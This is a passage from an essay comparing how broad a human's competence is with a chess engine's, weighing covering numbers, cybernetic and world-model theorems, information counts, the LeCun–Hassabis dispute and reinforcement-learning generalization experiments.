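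A third approach is to merge environments that call for the same behaviour. This has some appeal because the number of situations in a game is a poor guide to what it takes to play well. In a 2006 note, Fraenkel points out that a moderate-sized game of nim has more possible moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. Players take tokens from heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. The winning strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and always leave an even number of 1s in each column. This one rule covers every position. *C-IDS* (2026), which is about agents that don't know which of several contexts they are in, likewise removes one of any two contexts that are "policy invariant" within a small margin.

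The difficulty for our comparison is defining what it means for two environments to share their good policies. If it means that at least one policy does well in both, then chess and cooking count as one environment, because a policy can respond to what it observes, playing chess when it sees a board and cooking when it sees a stove. The same applies to everything else that an agent can recognise at a glance. Only environments that look alike but require different actions remain separate, such as two identical boxes with the reward behind different buttons, so this definition would give a human's environments almost no breadth.

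Suppose instead that we count two environments as the same only if every policy that does well in one also does well in the other. Chess and cooking are now separate, because some policy plays chess well and cooks badly. But for each starting position in chess, some policy plays well from that position and resigns from all the others. Each starting position therefore counts as a separate environment, which again splits chess into many tasks.

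A compromise is to merge two environments if a single program below some length does well in both. One chess program can handle all 960 starting positions, so they count as one environment. Chess and cooking stay separate if no program that short can do both. This gives the answer most people want, but it depends on the length limit and, like Legg and Hutter's score, on the reference machine.

It can also penalise general agents. The forum post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts two pictures of general intelligence, a single algorithm that works across domains and a bundle of narrow ones. According to the post, if improvement in one domain reliably carried over to all the others, we could say that there was only one domain, or a few. By that count, the more general the human mind is, the fewer environments it faces. The post gives some reason to think that humans are partly a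 bundle, since damage to one region of the brain can destroy the ability to recognise faces but not objects. Either way, if we want to measure generality by counting environments, the count can't depend on how general the agent is.

### Covering numbers

A distance between environments lets us measure the size of a set without deciding whether any two environments are exactly the same. We pick a margin ε and find the smallest number of representative environments such that every environment in the set lies within ε of one of them. This number is the set's covering number.

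Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, use the distance

d(μ, ν) = sup |V(π, μ, h) − V(π, ν, h)|

where V(π, μ, h) is the value that policy π can still expect in μ after history h, and "sup" means the largest difference over all policies and histories. Their learning algorithm keeps a list of environments that might be the real one. If two of them disagree enough about how much reward some policy would earn, the algorithm follows that policy for a while and compares the reward with the predictions. Over time, it discards environments whose predictions are too far off. When the remaining environments roughly agree, it follows the best policy for one of them.

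The number of steps on which this algorithm does noticeably worse than the best policy grows roughly in proportion to N, which is the number of environments or, for infinite sets, the covering number. Lattimore and colleagues also construct sets of environments where no algorithm can do much better. Unlike entropy, the covering number therefore limits how long an agent may need to find out which environment it is in.

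Chess is still very wide by this measure, because the distance considers all policies, including one that plays well from one starting position and resigns from the others. That puts the starting positions far apart, so we need 960 representatives. A real learner would not have to learn them one by one, because they share the same rules. Lattimore and colleagues note a similar problem with their result. For ordinary decision processes with finitely many states, their limit grows exponentially with the number of states, while the true figure grows at most with the square, because what an agent learns about one state rules out many environments at once.

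Covering numbers can also favour the human, for reasons not much better. *Provably Efficient Information-Directed Sampling Algorithms for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the possible two-player environments into κ^(SABH) cells, where S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions for the two players, H is the number of steps, and κ is the number of representatives needed for the probabilities of the next state. With 10 states, two actions each and five steps, the exponent is 200, so even κ = 10 would give 10^200 cells. Eyes and hands allow far more states and actions than a line of text, so the human's class is much larger by this count. But the count includes every environment that could exist behind an interface. Adding a webcam's images to Stockfish's input would increase it without enabling the engine to do anything new.

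*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) uses the logarithm of a covering number as part of its measure of how hard a problem is to learn. Splitting chess into 960 positions matters much less on this scale, because picking out one of them takes only about ten yes-or-no questions.

Covering numbers don't help if they are infinite. Suppose environment k gives a reward only at step k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Just before step k, environment k is about to give its reward and later ones are not, so any two of these environments differ by at least a fixed amount. For a small enough ε, no finite list of representatives covers them all. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for the class of all computable environments, no agent can have a finite guarantee of the kind their algorithm gives. So to compare a human with an engine, we have to limit how long the environments last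 or restrict the class in some other way.

### What can be proved

The strongest general result I could state without assuming that humans match engines at chess needs five assumptions.

1. Both agents face the same environment class M, and we fix their interfaces, tools and time limits in advance.
2. In each environment, the same threshold applies to both.
3. A measure m gives every set of environments in M a finite size that is never negative, and the sizes of sets that don't overlap add up.
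4. The engine reaches the threshold only in chess environments. Call the set of all chess environments in M K.
5. The environments outside K in which the human reaches the threshold have a total size greater than m(K).

The human's competence set is then larger than the engine's, even if the human loses every game of chess. The engine's set lies inside K, so its size is at most m(K), while the human's set includes the environments outside K, whose total size is greater than m(K). The same proof works for encountered sets if we replace "reaches the threshold" with "meets".

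An engine may also cope with a few environments outside chess, such as those that reward every agent whatever it does. Under any measure of this kind, the human is broader if and only if the environments where only the human copes have more total weight than those where only the engine copes, because environments where both cope add equally to both scores.

Covering numbers don't add up in this way, so we have to use inclusion again. Suppose the human copes in every environment in the engine's set, and also in one that is more than 2ε from all of them. By the triangle inequality, a representative within ε of the extra environment can't be within ε of any environment in the engine's set. The other representatives must already cover the engine's set, so the human's covering number is larger by at least one.

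Stockfish comes close to satisfying the assumption that the engine copes only with chess, and we choose the interface, the threshold and the measure. The remaining question is how much of the class chess takes up. Anyone who accepts the other assumptions but denies that the human is broader must hold that chess takes up at least as much of the class as everything people can do outside it. This is true of the list of 964 equally weighted tasks, because 960 of them are chess.

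## Theorems on what a wide range of environments forces an agent to contain

We may be able to compare the human and the engine by what each contains, without deciding how much of the world is chess. If no agent can succeed across a wide range of environments without some internal structure, such as a model of how its surroundings work, we can look for that structure instead of counting environments. This works better for ruling out breadth than for establishing it, because an agent may have the structure for another reason, for instance because a programmer wrote it in. How much we learn also depends on what each theorem means by "wide".

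### Requisite variety

The oldest of these results is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It concerns regulators, meaning anything that keeps disturbances from affecting what an organism or machine needs to hold steady. One of Ashby's examples is the thermostat in a water bath. The better the thermostat, the less anyone can learn from the bath's temperature record about the draughts and cold objects that disturbed it.

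Suppose the water should stay at 37 degrees, and the heater has two settings, off and on, where "on" adds one degree.

| Disturbance | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37° | 38° |
| Cools the water by 1° | 36° | 37° |
| Cools the water by 2° | 35° | 36° |
| Cools the water by 3° | 34° | 35° |

If the thermostat switches the heater off, on, off and on in these four cases, the bath reaches 37, 37, 35 and 35 degrees. Every rule produces at least two different temperatures, because each temperature appears at most once in each column. To reach 37 degrees every time, the heater needs four settings and the thermostat has to distinguish all four disturbances.

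*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the general rule:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, measured here as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. D is the set of disturbances, R the set of responses and E the set of outcomes. K is the variety absorbed by passive protection, such as insulation round the bath. In the example, V(D) is 2 bits, V(R) is 1 bit and K is 0, so V(E) is at least 1 bit.

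This measure counts the disturbances an agent has to tell apart. It is precise, but it isn't what people mean by breadth. A thermostat with a million settings for a million disturbances has about 20 bits of variety, while a person who responds correctly to requests for our five tasks, from chess to comforting a friend, has only 2.32 bits. We could divide the person's responses more finely, but that raises the same problem as splitting chess into 960 tasks. Ashby accepted that such counts depend on what an observer can distinguish, and wrote that a very large system has no unique behaviour "apart from a given observer".

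An agent can also survive many disturbances without telling them apart. Ashby observes that genes give a tortoise a shell for protection and a human a brain. The shell works against many different attackers in the same way, so most of its effect counts toward K rather than R.

The law is of little use for chess because it assumes that the same response to different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. If only the result of the game counts, the same move can win in many positions, so a player need not distinguish them. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the principle "a limited tautology" that suits certain control problems but fails as a general law.

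### The good regulator theorem and its repair

Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that the best regulators must contain a model of what they regulate. They concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it is successful and efficient.

In their setting, a system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they vary as little as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has one definite response to each state.

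To prove it, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator chooses at random between two responses with different outcomes. If it chose the response with the more common outcome more often, the entropy would fall. For example, two outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit if their probabilities are 50 and 50 percent, and 0.97 bits if they are 60 and 40 percent. But an optimal regulator already keeps the entropy at its minimum, so all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. We can then keep one response for each state and drop the rest.

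A rule that assigns a response to each state is a model only in a very weak sense. John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator would qualify even if it only copied its input. By the same definition, a program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order contains a model of chess. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models. The theorem also involves only one system and one criterion of success, so it has no bearing on breadth.

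Wentworth's repair makes breadth one of the conditions. The regulator receives information in two stages and has to remember what matters from the first. Memory uses resources, so the regulator stores only what it needs to make optimal decisions. The later information determines which of several decision problems, or "games", it faces.

Suppose you can see from the morning clouds whether the chance of rain is 20, 60 or 70 percent. If your only later decision is whether to take an umbrella, and you take one whenever rain is more likely than not, you can forget the difference between 60 and 70. But if a friend might instead offer you a bet that is worth taking only when the chance is above 65 percent, you have to remember which of the three forecasts applies.

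The general proof uses the same reasoning. A memory that holds no more than it needs doesn't distinguish between two observations that imply the same probabilities for the system's state, because the same play is then optimal in every game. It has to distinguish between them if they imply different probabilities and at least one game calls for different play. The memory therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities the regulator should assign to the system's states, which makes it a much better candidate for a model.

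Wentworth calls a set of games "sufficiently rich" if, for any two observations with different implications, some game calls for different play. The number of games hardly matters. The umbrella and the bet are enough for the three forecasts, but a thousand decisions that depend only on whether rain is more likely than not would not be. This definition avoids the trouble with splitting, because near-copies of a game add nothing unless they separate observations that the other games don't. But it measures richness relative to one system, so it can't be used to compare games about the weather with games about a chessboard.

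Stockfish also doesn't meet the theorem's main condition. The program that runs it can send the complete position with each request for a move, so the engine doesn't have to keep any information from earlier requests.

### Adapting to changes in the environment

Two more recent theorems come from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. A local intervention changes one variable without regard to the others, such as moving an object or removing a symptom. The paper defines a wide range of environments as one where the agent has to cope with every local intervention on every variable, and with every random mixture of them. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain.

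They prove that, for almost all environments of this kind, an agent's optimal policies under all these changes determine the entire causal network behind its reward, including variables it never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases in which a variable has no effect on the expected reward. If the agent falls short of the optimum by at most δ, its policies determine an approximate network whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. They also prove the converse, that such a network is enough to find good policies.

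The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient before examining them, and should treat whenever the chance of a disease is above 20 percent. We tell the doctor that another ward has already cured a random fraction q of the patients, and we raise q until the doctor stops treating. If this happens at q = 0.6, then 0.4 times the original chance is 20 percent, so the original chance was 50 percent. To find the direction of the arrow between the disease and fever, we tell the doctor that a drug has suppressed every patient's fever. The value of q at which the doctor stops treating stays the same if the disease causes the fever, but it can change if the fever causes the disease.

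As stated, the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. Each move in chess changes the position, so the theorem doesn't cover playing a game, although Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the result. It does cover judging who is winning in a given position. The interventions would then put pieces on other squares, and a good engine handles those changes very well.

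Richens and Everitt list changes to the set of variables among the shifts that interventions don't naturally represent. A change from chess to cooking is such a shift, because the squares of a chessboard and the contents of a kitchen are different variables. An agent that adapts to every intervention in the theorem may therefore still be unable to move between chess and cooking.

### Pursuing many goals

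In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Complex goals put simple ones in sequence or offer alternatives. For example, a robot may have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. That goal has a depth of 3 because each of the two orders has three steps.

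An agent is general in this sense if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Now let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is ½ and the agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate on all goals up to depth 101, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value.

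In the proof, the agent has to take a certain action in a certain state ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals. Either a particular result must occur at most r times, or it must occur more than r times. If the result has a probability of 0.3, an optimal agent chooses "more than 2" at r = 2, which succeeds 62 percent of the time. At r = 3 it chooses "at most 3", which succeeds 65 percent of the time. Someone who sees only this switch can work out that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35, and more repetitions would narrow the range.

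The proof uses only n of the enormous number of composite goals up to that depth, so the agent doesn't have to be good at all of them. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered a model with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

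How far ahead an agent's goals reach matters more here than how varied they are. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next step even if its choices carry no information about the environment's transition probabilities. They also note that coping with new goals requires strictly less knowledge than coping with changed environments, since an agent can plan without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

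*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they can't fully see. For randomised agents, the proof requires δ to be below ½. Cifuentes also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, whereas the original proof uses goals that join a huge number of them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) drops the assumption that an agent is equally good at all goals and gives separate guarantees for separate transitions. An agent could then model some parts of its environment accurately and others poorly, which is probably closer to how people know a town.

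### The agent structure problem

These theorems show that an agent's choices contain information about its environment, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. The agent structure problem is whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like internal structure. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" and traces it to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant and a later version by Wentworth.

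Altair's group imagines running every policy in every environment of some class and keeping those that do well. The group hopes to prove that most of the policies kept have a world model, a way of planning and a representation of what they value. One obstacle is that a lookup table can list a good action for every history without having any of these parts. Chess programmers, for example, have built complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces. A table of histories grows exponentially with the length of the history, so the group limits the length of the policies' programs.

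The environment class has to be diverse as well. A policy that keeps to the left-hand wall solves every maze without loops, so even a million such mazes would be a narrow class by this standard. This seems a promising way to define width, but the group has not settled on a class. It might contain only simple random processes, or all computable environments. If the class is infinite, weighting the environments by description length would again require choosing a reference machine.

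The behaviour needs a better definition too. In the comments on Wentworth's version, *Clarifying the agent like structure problem*, a reader points out that a black hole, which has no model and does no planning, steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states. The reply is that this case might only show that the description of the problem is missing something.

Stockfish has all three parts, since it encodes the rules of chess, searches ahead and scores positions. An agent that handles only chess can therefore have this structure, so proving the conjecture wouldn't show that chess engines are narrow.

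### What the theorems imply about a chess engine

Chess comes close to meeting the conditions of the 2025 theorem. It has finitely many positions, and the rules never change. Pawns can't move backwards, so a player can't return to every earlier position within one game, but starting a new game whenever one ends fixes this. We also need an opponent who doesn't improve over time and who plays every legal move with some probability.

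The standard version of Stockfish pursues only the goal of winning, so users can't ask it to bring a knight to f3 twice before castling. But a programmer could make it search for ways to achieve such goals by changing how it scores positions and recording which steps it has completed. With enough time to search, the modified engine would meet the conditions for goals within chess.

The theorem would then imply that the engine contains an accurate model of chess, which we already knew because its programmers wrote the rules into it. A given move changes the board in only one way, so P is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. The model leaves out the tournament hall and the opponent's face, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

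The opponent's replies are less certain than the rules. Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, which beginners often don't. If the goals included luring a particular beginner into a trap, a successful agent would have to know how often that beginner falls for it. A human coach may know this better than the engine does, but that would be a difference within chess, and a programmer could reduce it by adding a model of the opponent.

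The theorems also imply that a person who can reliably carry out long sequences of errands in a town must have a fairly accurate model of the town, at least if we treat it as finite and stable. Stockfish can't do the errands because it has no model of the town. Similarly, somebody who has never learned the rules of chess can't reliably carry out long plans on the board. Each agent has a model of the environment in which it succeeds, but we can't tell from the theorems which environment is wider.

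Whether the human's models cover more than the engine's depends on how we measure them. A full list of what every move does in every position would be vastly longer for chess than for a simplified map of a town, so by that measure the engine's model would be larger. If we measured by the shortest program instead, the human's would probably be larger, since a real town, like a kitchen, takes a longer program to describe than chess does.

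## Counting positions, functions and bits

Even if no theorem tells us what fraction of the world chess makes up, we can still try to estimate the size of each agent's environment. People have counted chess positions fairly precisely, but nobody has counted the situations in a human life. The nearest figures come from neuroscience, and they measure how much information passes through a person each second.

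### Chess in bits

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) contains the best-known estimates of the size of chess. In master games a player usually has about 30 legal moves, so White's move and Black's reply can be combined in roughly 1,000 ways. Shannon took a typical game to last 40 moves on each side, which makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. He wrote that a machine working through one game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, but the division gives about 10^106 years.

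Different games can reach the same position, so there are far fewer positions than games. Shannon estimated roughly 10^43 positions by counting the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares. His count leaves out every position that follows a capture and includes impossible ones, such as those with a pawn on its own back rank.

The current estimate of the number of legal chess positions is about 4.8 × 10^44. It comes from a sampling project that the computer scientist John Tromp (2025) explains in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. The project started from a set of 8.7 × 10^45 positions that contains all the legal ones. Tromp drew two million of these at random and, with several helpers, found for each one either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game can. About 5.5 percent were legal, and the resulting estimate has a margin of error below 1 percent at 95 percent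 confidence.

We convert a count into bits by taking its base-2 logarithm. Picking out one of 4.8 × 10^44 equally likely positions takes about 148 bits, or 148 yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining possibilities. Even large errors in the count change the number of bits only slightly. Shannon's figure is about fifty times too low but still gives 143 bits. In *John's Chess Playground*, Tromp lists an upper bound that Will Entriken proved in 2006 for the number of diagrams, which are arrangements of pieces regardless of whose turn it is. That bound is about 50,000 times the current estimate for positions but adds only 16 bits.

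Almost all of these positions are unlikely to come up in play by people or engines, and most would look strange to a chess player. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) reports a proof by Stefan Steinerberger that at most about 1.53 × 10^40 legal diagrams are possible without promotion. Even allowing for whose turn it is and for castling and en passant rights, these account for less than 1 percent of legal positions. The rest can arise only after at least one pawn has promoted.

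### A person in bits

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person's senses take in about 10^9 bits a second and that the person's behaviour amounts to about 10.

A cone cell, one of the eye's light receptors, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this signal, and the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits a second to the brain.

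The second figure comes from many different tasks. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, far less than the number of keys on the keyboard would suggest, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister use similar reasoning to get about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 7 for Tetris, 12 for inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

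With these two rates, we can convert chess into time.

| Item | Bits | As sensory input | As behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply out of 30 legal moves | 4.9 | 0.005 microseconds | 0.5 seconds |
| One legal position | 148 | 0.15 microseconds | 15 seconds |
| One game of 40 moves a side | 399 | 0.4 microseconds | 40 seconds |

The estimate of 15 seconds assumes a round figure of 10 bits per second. Using the rate from the fastest task would give 3 seconds, and the slowest would give 30. The order of a shuffled deck of cards contains 226 bits, and the 2018 world record holder memorised a deck in under 13 seconds. At that rate, a random legal position would take about 8 seconds. A strong player would probably need less time for a position from a real game, because real positions are more predictable. Typists also depend on predictability and slow down sharply when the characters are random.

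Chess looks tiny compared with sensory input, since one second of input contains enough bits to specify almost 7 million positions. It looks much larger compared with behaviour, because at the rate people express information through their actions, specifying a single position takes about 15 seconds. Zheng and Meister call the ratio between the two rates, about a hundred million, perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. An argument about breadth is therefore weak if it depends on which rate we choose.

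The 148 bits describe the size of a set. The other two figures are rates of information flow, which don't measure breadth because a fast flow can be monotonous. If Stockfish received 7 million random legal positions every second, it would take in about as many bits per second as a person's senses do while still only playing chess.

The same goes for behaviour. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and lives for 80 years produces about 17 billion bits at 10 bits a second. Forty chess moves with 30 options each come to about 200 bits, so 10,000 copies of Stockfish playing one-minute games would produce as many bits in about six days. This overstates the engine's output, because a strong player would never consider most legal moves, just as a typist would never type most strings of letters. But dividing the output by ten would only extend the six days to about two months. A person who did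 nothing but play Tetris would also come close to the usual human rate.

### Variation that makes no difference

Raw counts also include differences that don't affect what an agent should do. The extreme case is Legg and Hutter's complicated environment in which every action earns full reward. We can build a chess version by giving both players full reward whatever the result. It has the same 4.8 × 10^44 positions, at 148 bits each, but no move is better than any other.

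Most of the 10^9 bits a second that reach a player's eyes, including those from the spectators, the grain of the table and the flicker of the lights, have almost no effect on which move is best. The human's environment looks vast beside the engine's partly because it includes this information, which the person typing moves into Stockfish leaves out of the engine's input.

Zheng and Meister exclude variation that does not matter to the task when they measure behaviour. For example, they ignore how hard a typist strikes each key. They do not filter their figure for the senses in this way, so their ratio of a hundred million compares a filtered count with an unfiltered one.

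They also give an example of how little a rich stream of input can teach an animal. In a classic experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which rewired part of their visual cortex. Edges in the natural world span all 180 degrees of orientation, but the kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees. Learning this restricted range completely takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, although the kittens' eyes must have taken in billions of bits.

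Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. But their score weights each environment by the complexity of the environment itself, because an agent's hypotheses cover the whole environment, including the parts that never affect its reward. Irrelevant detail therefore changes the weights. If describing the tournament hall adds 1,000 bits to the shortest program for chess, chess in that hall has 2^1000 times less weight than chess alone, although the right moves are the same.

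### Counting only the bits that change the best action

The natural repair is to count only information that changes what the agent should do. Suppose an agent may face any of 1,000 equally likely situations. Telling them all apart takes about 10 bits. But if the best action is to recapture a piece in 900 of them and to retreat in the other 100, the agent needs only the entropy of the best action:

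H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

If several actions are equally good, we choose among them to minimize H. In the environment where every action earns full reward, the agent can always take the same action, so H is 0.

For chess, H is at most 4.9 bits a move if there are 30 legal moves, much less than 148. But the same limit applies to anyone with 30 options, such as a cook choosing the next step. This count removes most of the differences between environments along with the irrelevant variation.

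To recover those differences, we have to look at the whole rule that assigns a best action to every situation. Shannon imagined such a rule for chess as a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every position. Using Tromp's count of positions and 4.9 bits per entry, the dictionary would contain about 2.4 × 10^45 bits.

The table would also be extremely compressible, because a short program could generate it. Shannon describes such a program, which searches as an engine does but follows every line of play to the end of the game. It needs no evaluation function and little more than the rules of chess, so a few thousand bits might be enough. The same set of best moves therefore takes 10^45 bits as a table and perhaps 10^4 as a program.

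Perfect chess is a fairly easy problem by Legg and Hutter's definition of difficulty because it has a short solution, though that solution would take far too long to run. Some measures of complexity add the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, but for 10^120 steps this adds only about 400 bits. No one knows how short a program could be if it had to play perfectly on an ordinary computer within the time limits of a game. Shannon thought that chess, unlike nim, probably has no simple and exact rule for judging positions.

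For humans, the difficulty comes earlier, because identifying a best action requires a definition of success. Zheng and Meister measure only tasks with a criterion for a correct solution, and they note that this leaves out activities such as dancing and dreaming. Comforting a friend would be at least as hard to score. If someone supplied the criteria, the shortest program that could run a household, feed a family and maintain friendships would very probably be longer than the shortest one that plays good chess. Of the counts so far, this one best supports the everyday claim. But the comparison is a judgment about programs nobody has written, and program length depends on the reference machine.

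### The dispute over possible functions

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis quarreled mostly about a larger count, the number of functions an agent could compute. According to The Decoder, LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence".

LeCun has explained the idea elsewhere with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either active or inactive, the eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 different signals. There are then 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for answering yes or no to every signal, and a rule for answering "is there a cat?" is one of them. If a complete description of a brain takes 10^16 bits, brains can differ in at most 2^(10^16) ways, so they can implement at most that many rules. The exponent 10^16 has 17 digits, while the exponent 2^1,000,000 has more than 300,000, so brains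 can implement only a tiny fraction of the possible rules.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, made the same argument at length in 2026. They say that people who call humans general may be claiming that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, or that a human can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that both claims are circular, because people who make them define generality by what humans do and then treat humans as the model of it.

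The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every finite agent, including chess engines. There are about 30^(4.8 × 10^44), or 2^(2.4 × 10^45), chess strategies that always play the same move in the same position. Engines that fit in 10^9 bits (125 megabytes), including their networks, can play at most 2^(10^9) of them. By this count, Stockfish is extremely specialised even within chess, although it beats the best human players. The count is misleading because almost all the strategies Stockfish can't play are patternless lists of moves that lose. Almost all the rules a brain can't implement are patternless too, and the no-free-lunch theorems have the same problem because they count every function equally.

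Comparing the two agents' limits with each other, instead of with the total, would only compare their storage. The brain's limit of 2^(10^16) is far above the engine's 2^(10^9), but a large enough drive full of chess tables would put the engine ahead without helping it with tasks outside chess, such as finding city hall.

In a reply on X that separated general from universal intelligence, Hassabis treated generality as a property of an architecture and what it could learn in principle. He described both human brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines", after the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite a post by Elon Musk agreeing with Hassabis.

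Goldfeder and colleagues deny the confusion and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and add that it would hardly matter if they were, since people have finite memory, time and attention. The second point seems right to the extent that we care about what agents actually do. Being able to reproduce one second of Stockfish's search by hand in 950 years does not make a person good at chess. Hassabis had already conceded part of this, writing that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it is learning. So the two sides disagree less about human limits than about whether "general" is a good word for the abilities people have within those limits.

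By Hassabis's definition, Stockfish is narrower than a person because it answers every position with a chess move and learns nothing from it. But the laptop that runs Stockfish can run any program, so the definition treats it as equal in generality to a person, even if nobody has ever installed anything on it but a chess engine. That makes the definition suitable for rating architectures but less helpful for finding out which agent handles more environments.

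Goldfeder and colleagues, who are on LeCun's side, want to judge AI systems by how quickly they acquire new skills, because the list of possible skills has no end. A person can learn the rules of an unfamiliar board game in an evening and play it passably, while a finished copy of Stockfish never learns it. By this standard, which doesn't involve counting functions, Magnus Carlsen would rank well above the engine that beats him, even though Goldfeder and colleagues call human generality an illusion. They restrict the standard to tasks that have "utility", but leave open how to define it.

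## Experiments that vary or share the set of environments

Researchers can run experiments instead of counting functions or bits. Some experiments train a learner on more and more environments and record when it starts to cope with new ones. Others put different agents into the same environments and compare their scores. Neither requires measuring the whole world, but someone has to build or choose the environments, and that choice can determine much of the result.

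### Training on more and more environments

Experiments of the first kind usually rely on a contextual decision process. This is a family of environments μ_c in which a parameter c, called the context, fixes the details of each member. In a video game, c can be the number from which a program generates a level. In Fischer random chess, it would be the starting position, from 1 to 960. Experimenters draw n contexts at random, train an agent π on those alone, and compare two averages:

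training score = average of V(π, μ_c) over the n training contexts

test score = average of V(π, μ_c) over the whole family

If the agent has only memorised its training environments, the first average is much higher than the second.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a simple game they wrote for the purpose. A character has to get from the left of a level to a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited supply of levels, of which it saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. The table gives the percentage of levels that two kinds of neural network solved.

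| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With 100 training levels, both networks played those levels almost perfectly and failed on a third of new ones.

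We can take as a measure the size of the smallest training set that brings the test score within, say, five points of the training score. Among the sizes that Cobbe and colleagues tried, this is 8,000 CoinRun levels for the small network and 4,000 for the deeper one.

Near-duplicates don't inflate this measure, as they do entropy and most of the other counts. Suppose we trained a learner on some of the 960 starting positions in Fischer random chess and tested it on the rest. If training on 20 positions were enough for it to do well on the others, the 960 would count as about 20 environments for that learner, however finely anyone had divided chess. We also wouldn't have to judge by eye how similar two positions are.

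But the number depends on the learner, as the two networks show, and on the training method. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of 500 levels, the agents did better on new levels if some of the agents' moves were replaced with random ones during training.

The number of environments an agent needs also doesn't track how varied they look to people. Cobbe and colleagues generated square mazes, from 3 to 25 cells wide, in which the agent sees only the cells around it. Mazes surely look more alike to a person than CoinRun levels do, yet the deeper network, with a memory added, needed 64,000 of them to come within five points. The number seems to reflect how hard it is to find the rule that the environments share, rather than how much they differ.

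A small gap doesn't guarantee success either. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, an agent trained on 6,400 levels had almost no gap and scored 11.4 on new levels. With 409,600 training levels, it scored 15.2. So we need a threshold for competence here too, and adding one changes the result. If we require an agent to solve 90 percent of new CoinRun levels, the deeper network needs 2,000 training levels, while the small network succeeds only with the unlimited supply of levels.

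The follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), extended the experiment to 16 games, together called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In a further test, the agents always met the levels in the same order and had to finish one to reach the next. In most games they became good at the first several levels and appeared to be learning the game. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

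In both studies, the same program generates the training and test levels, so the results show how well an agent generalizes within a family of levels that the designers chose. An agent that masters every possible CoinRun level still plays only CoinRun. Stockfish would do extremely well on a similar test made of chess positions.

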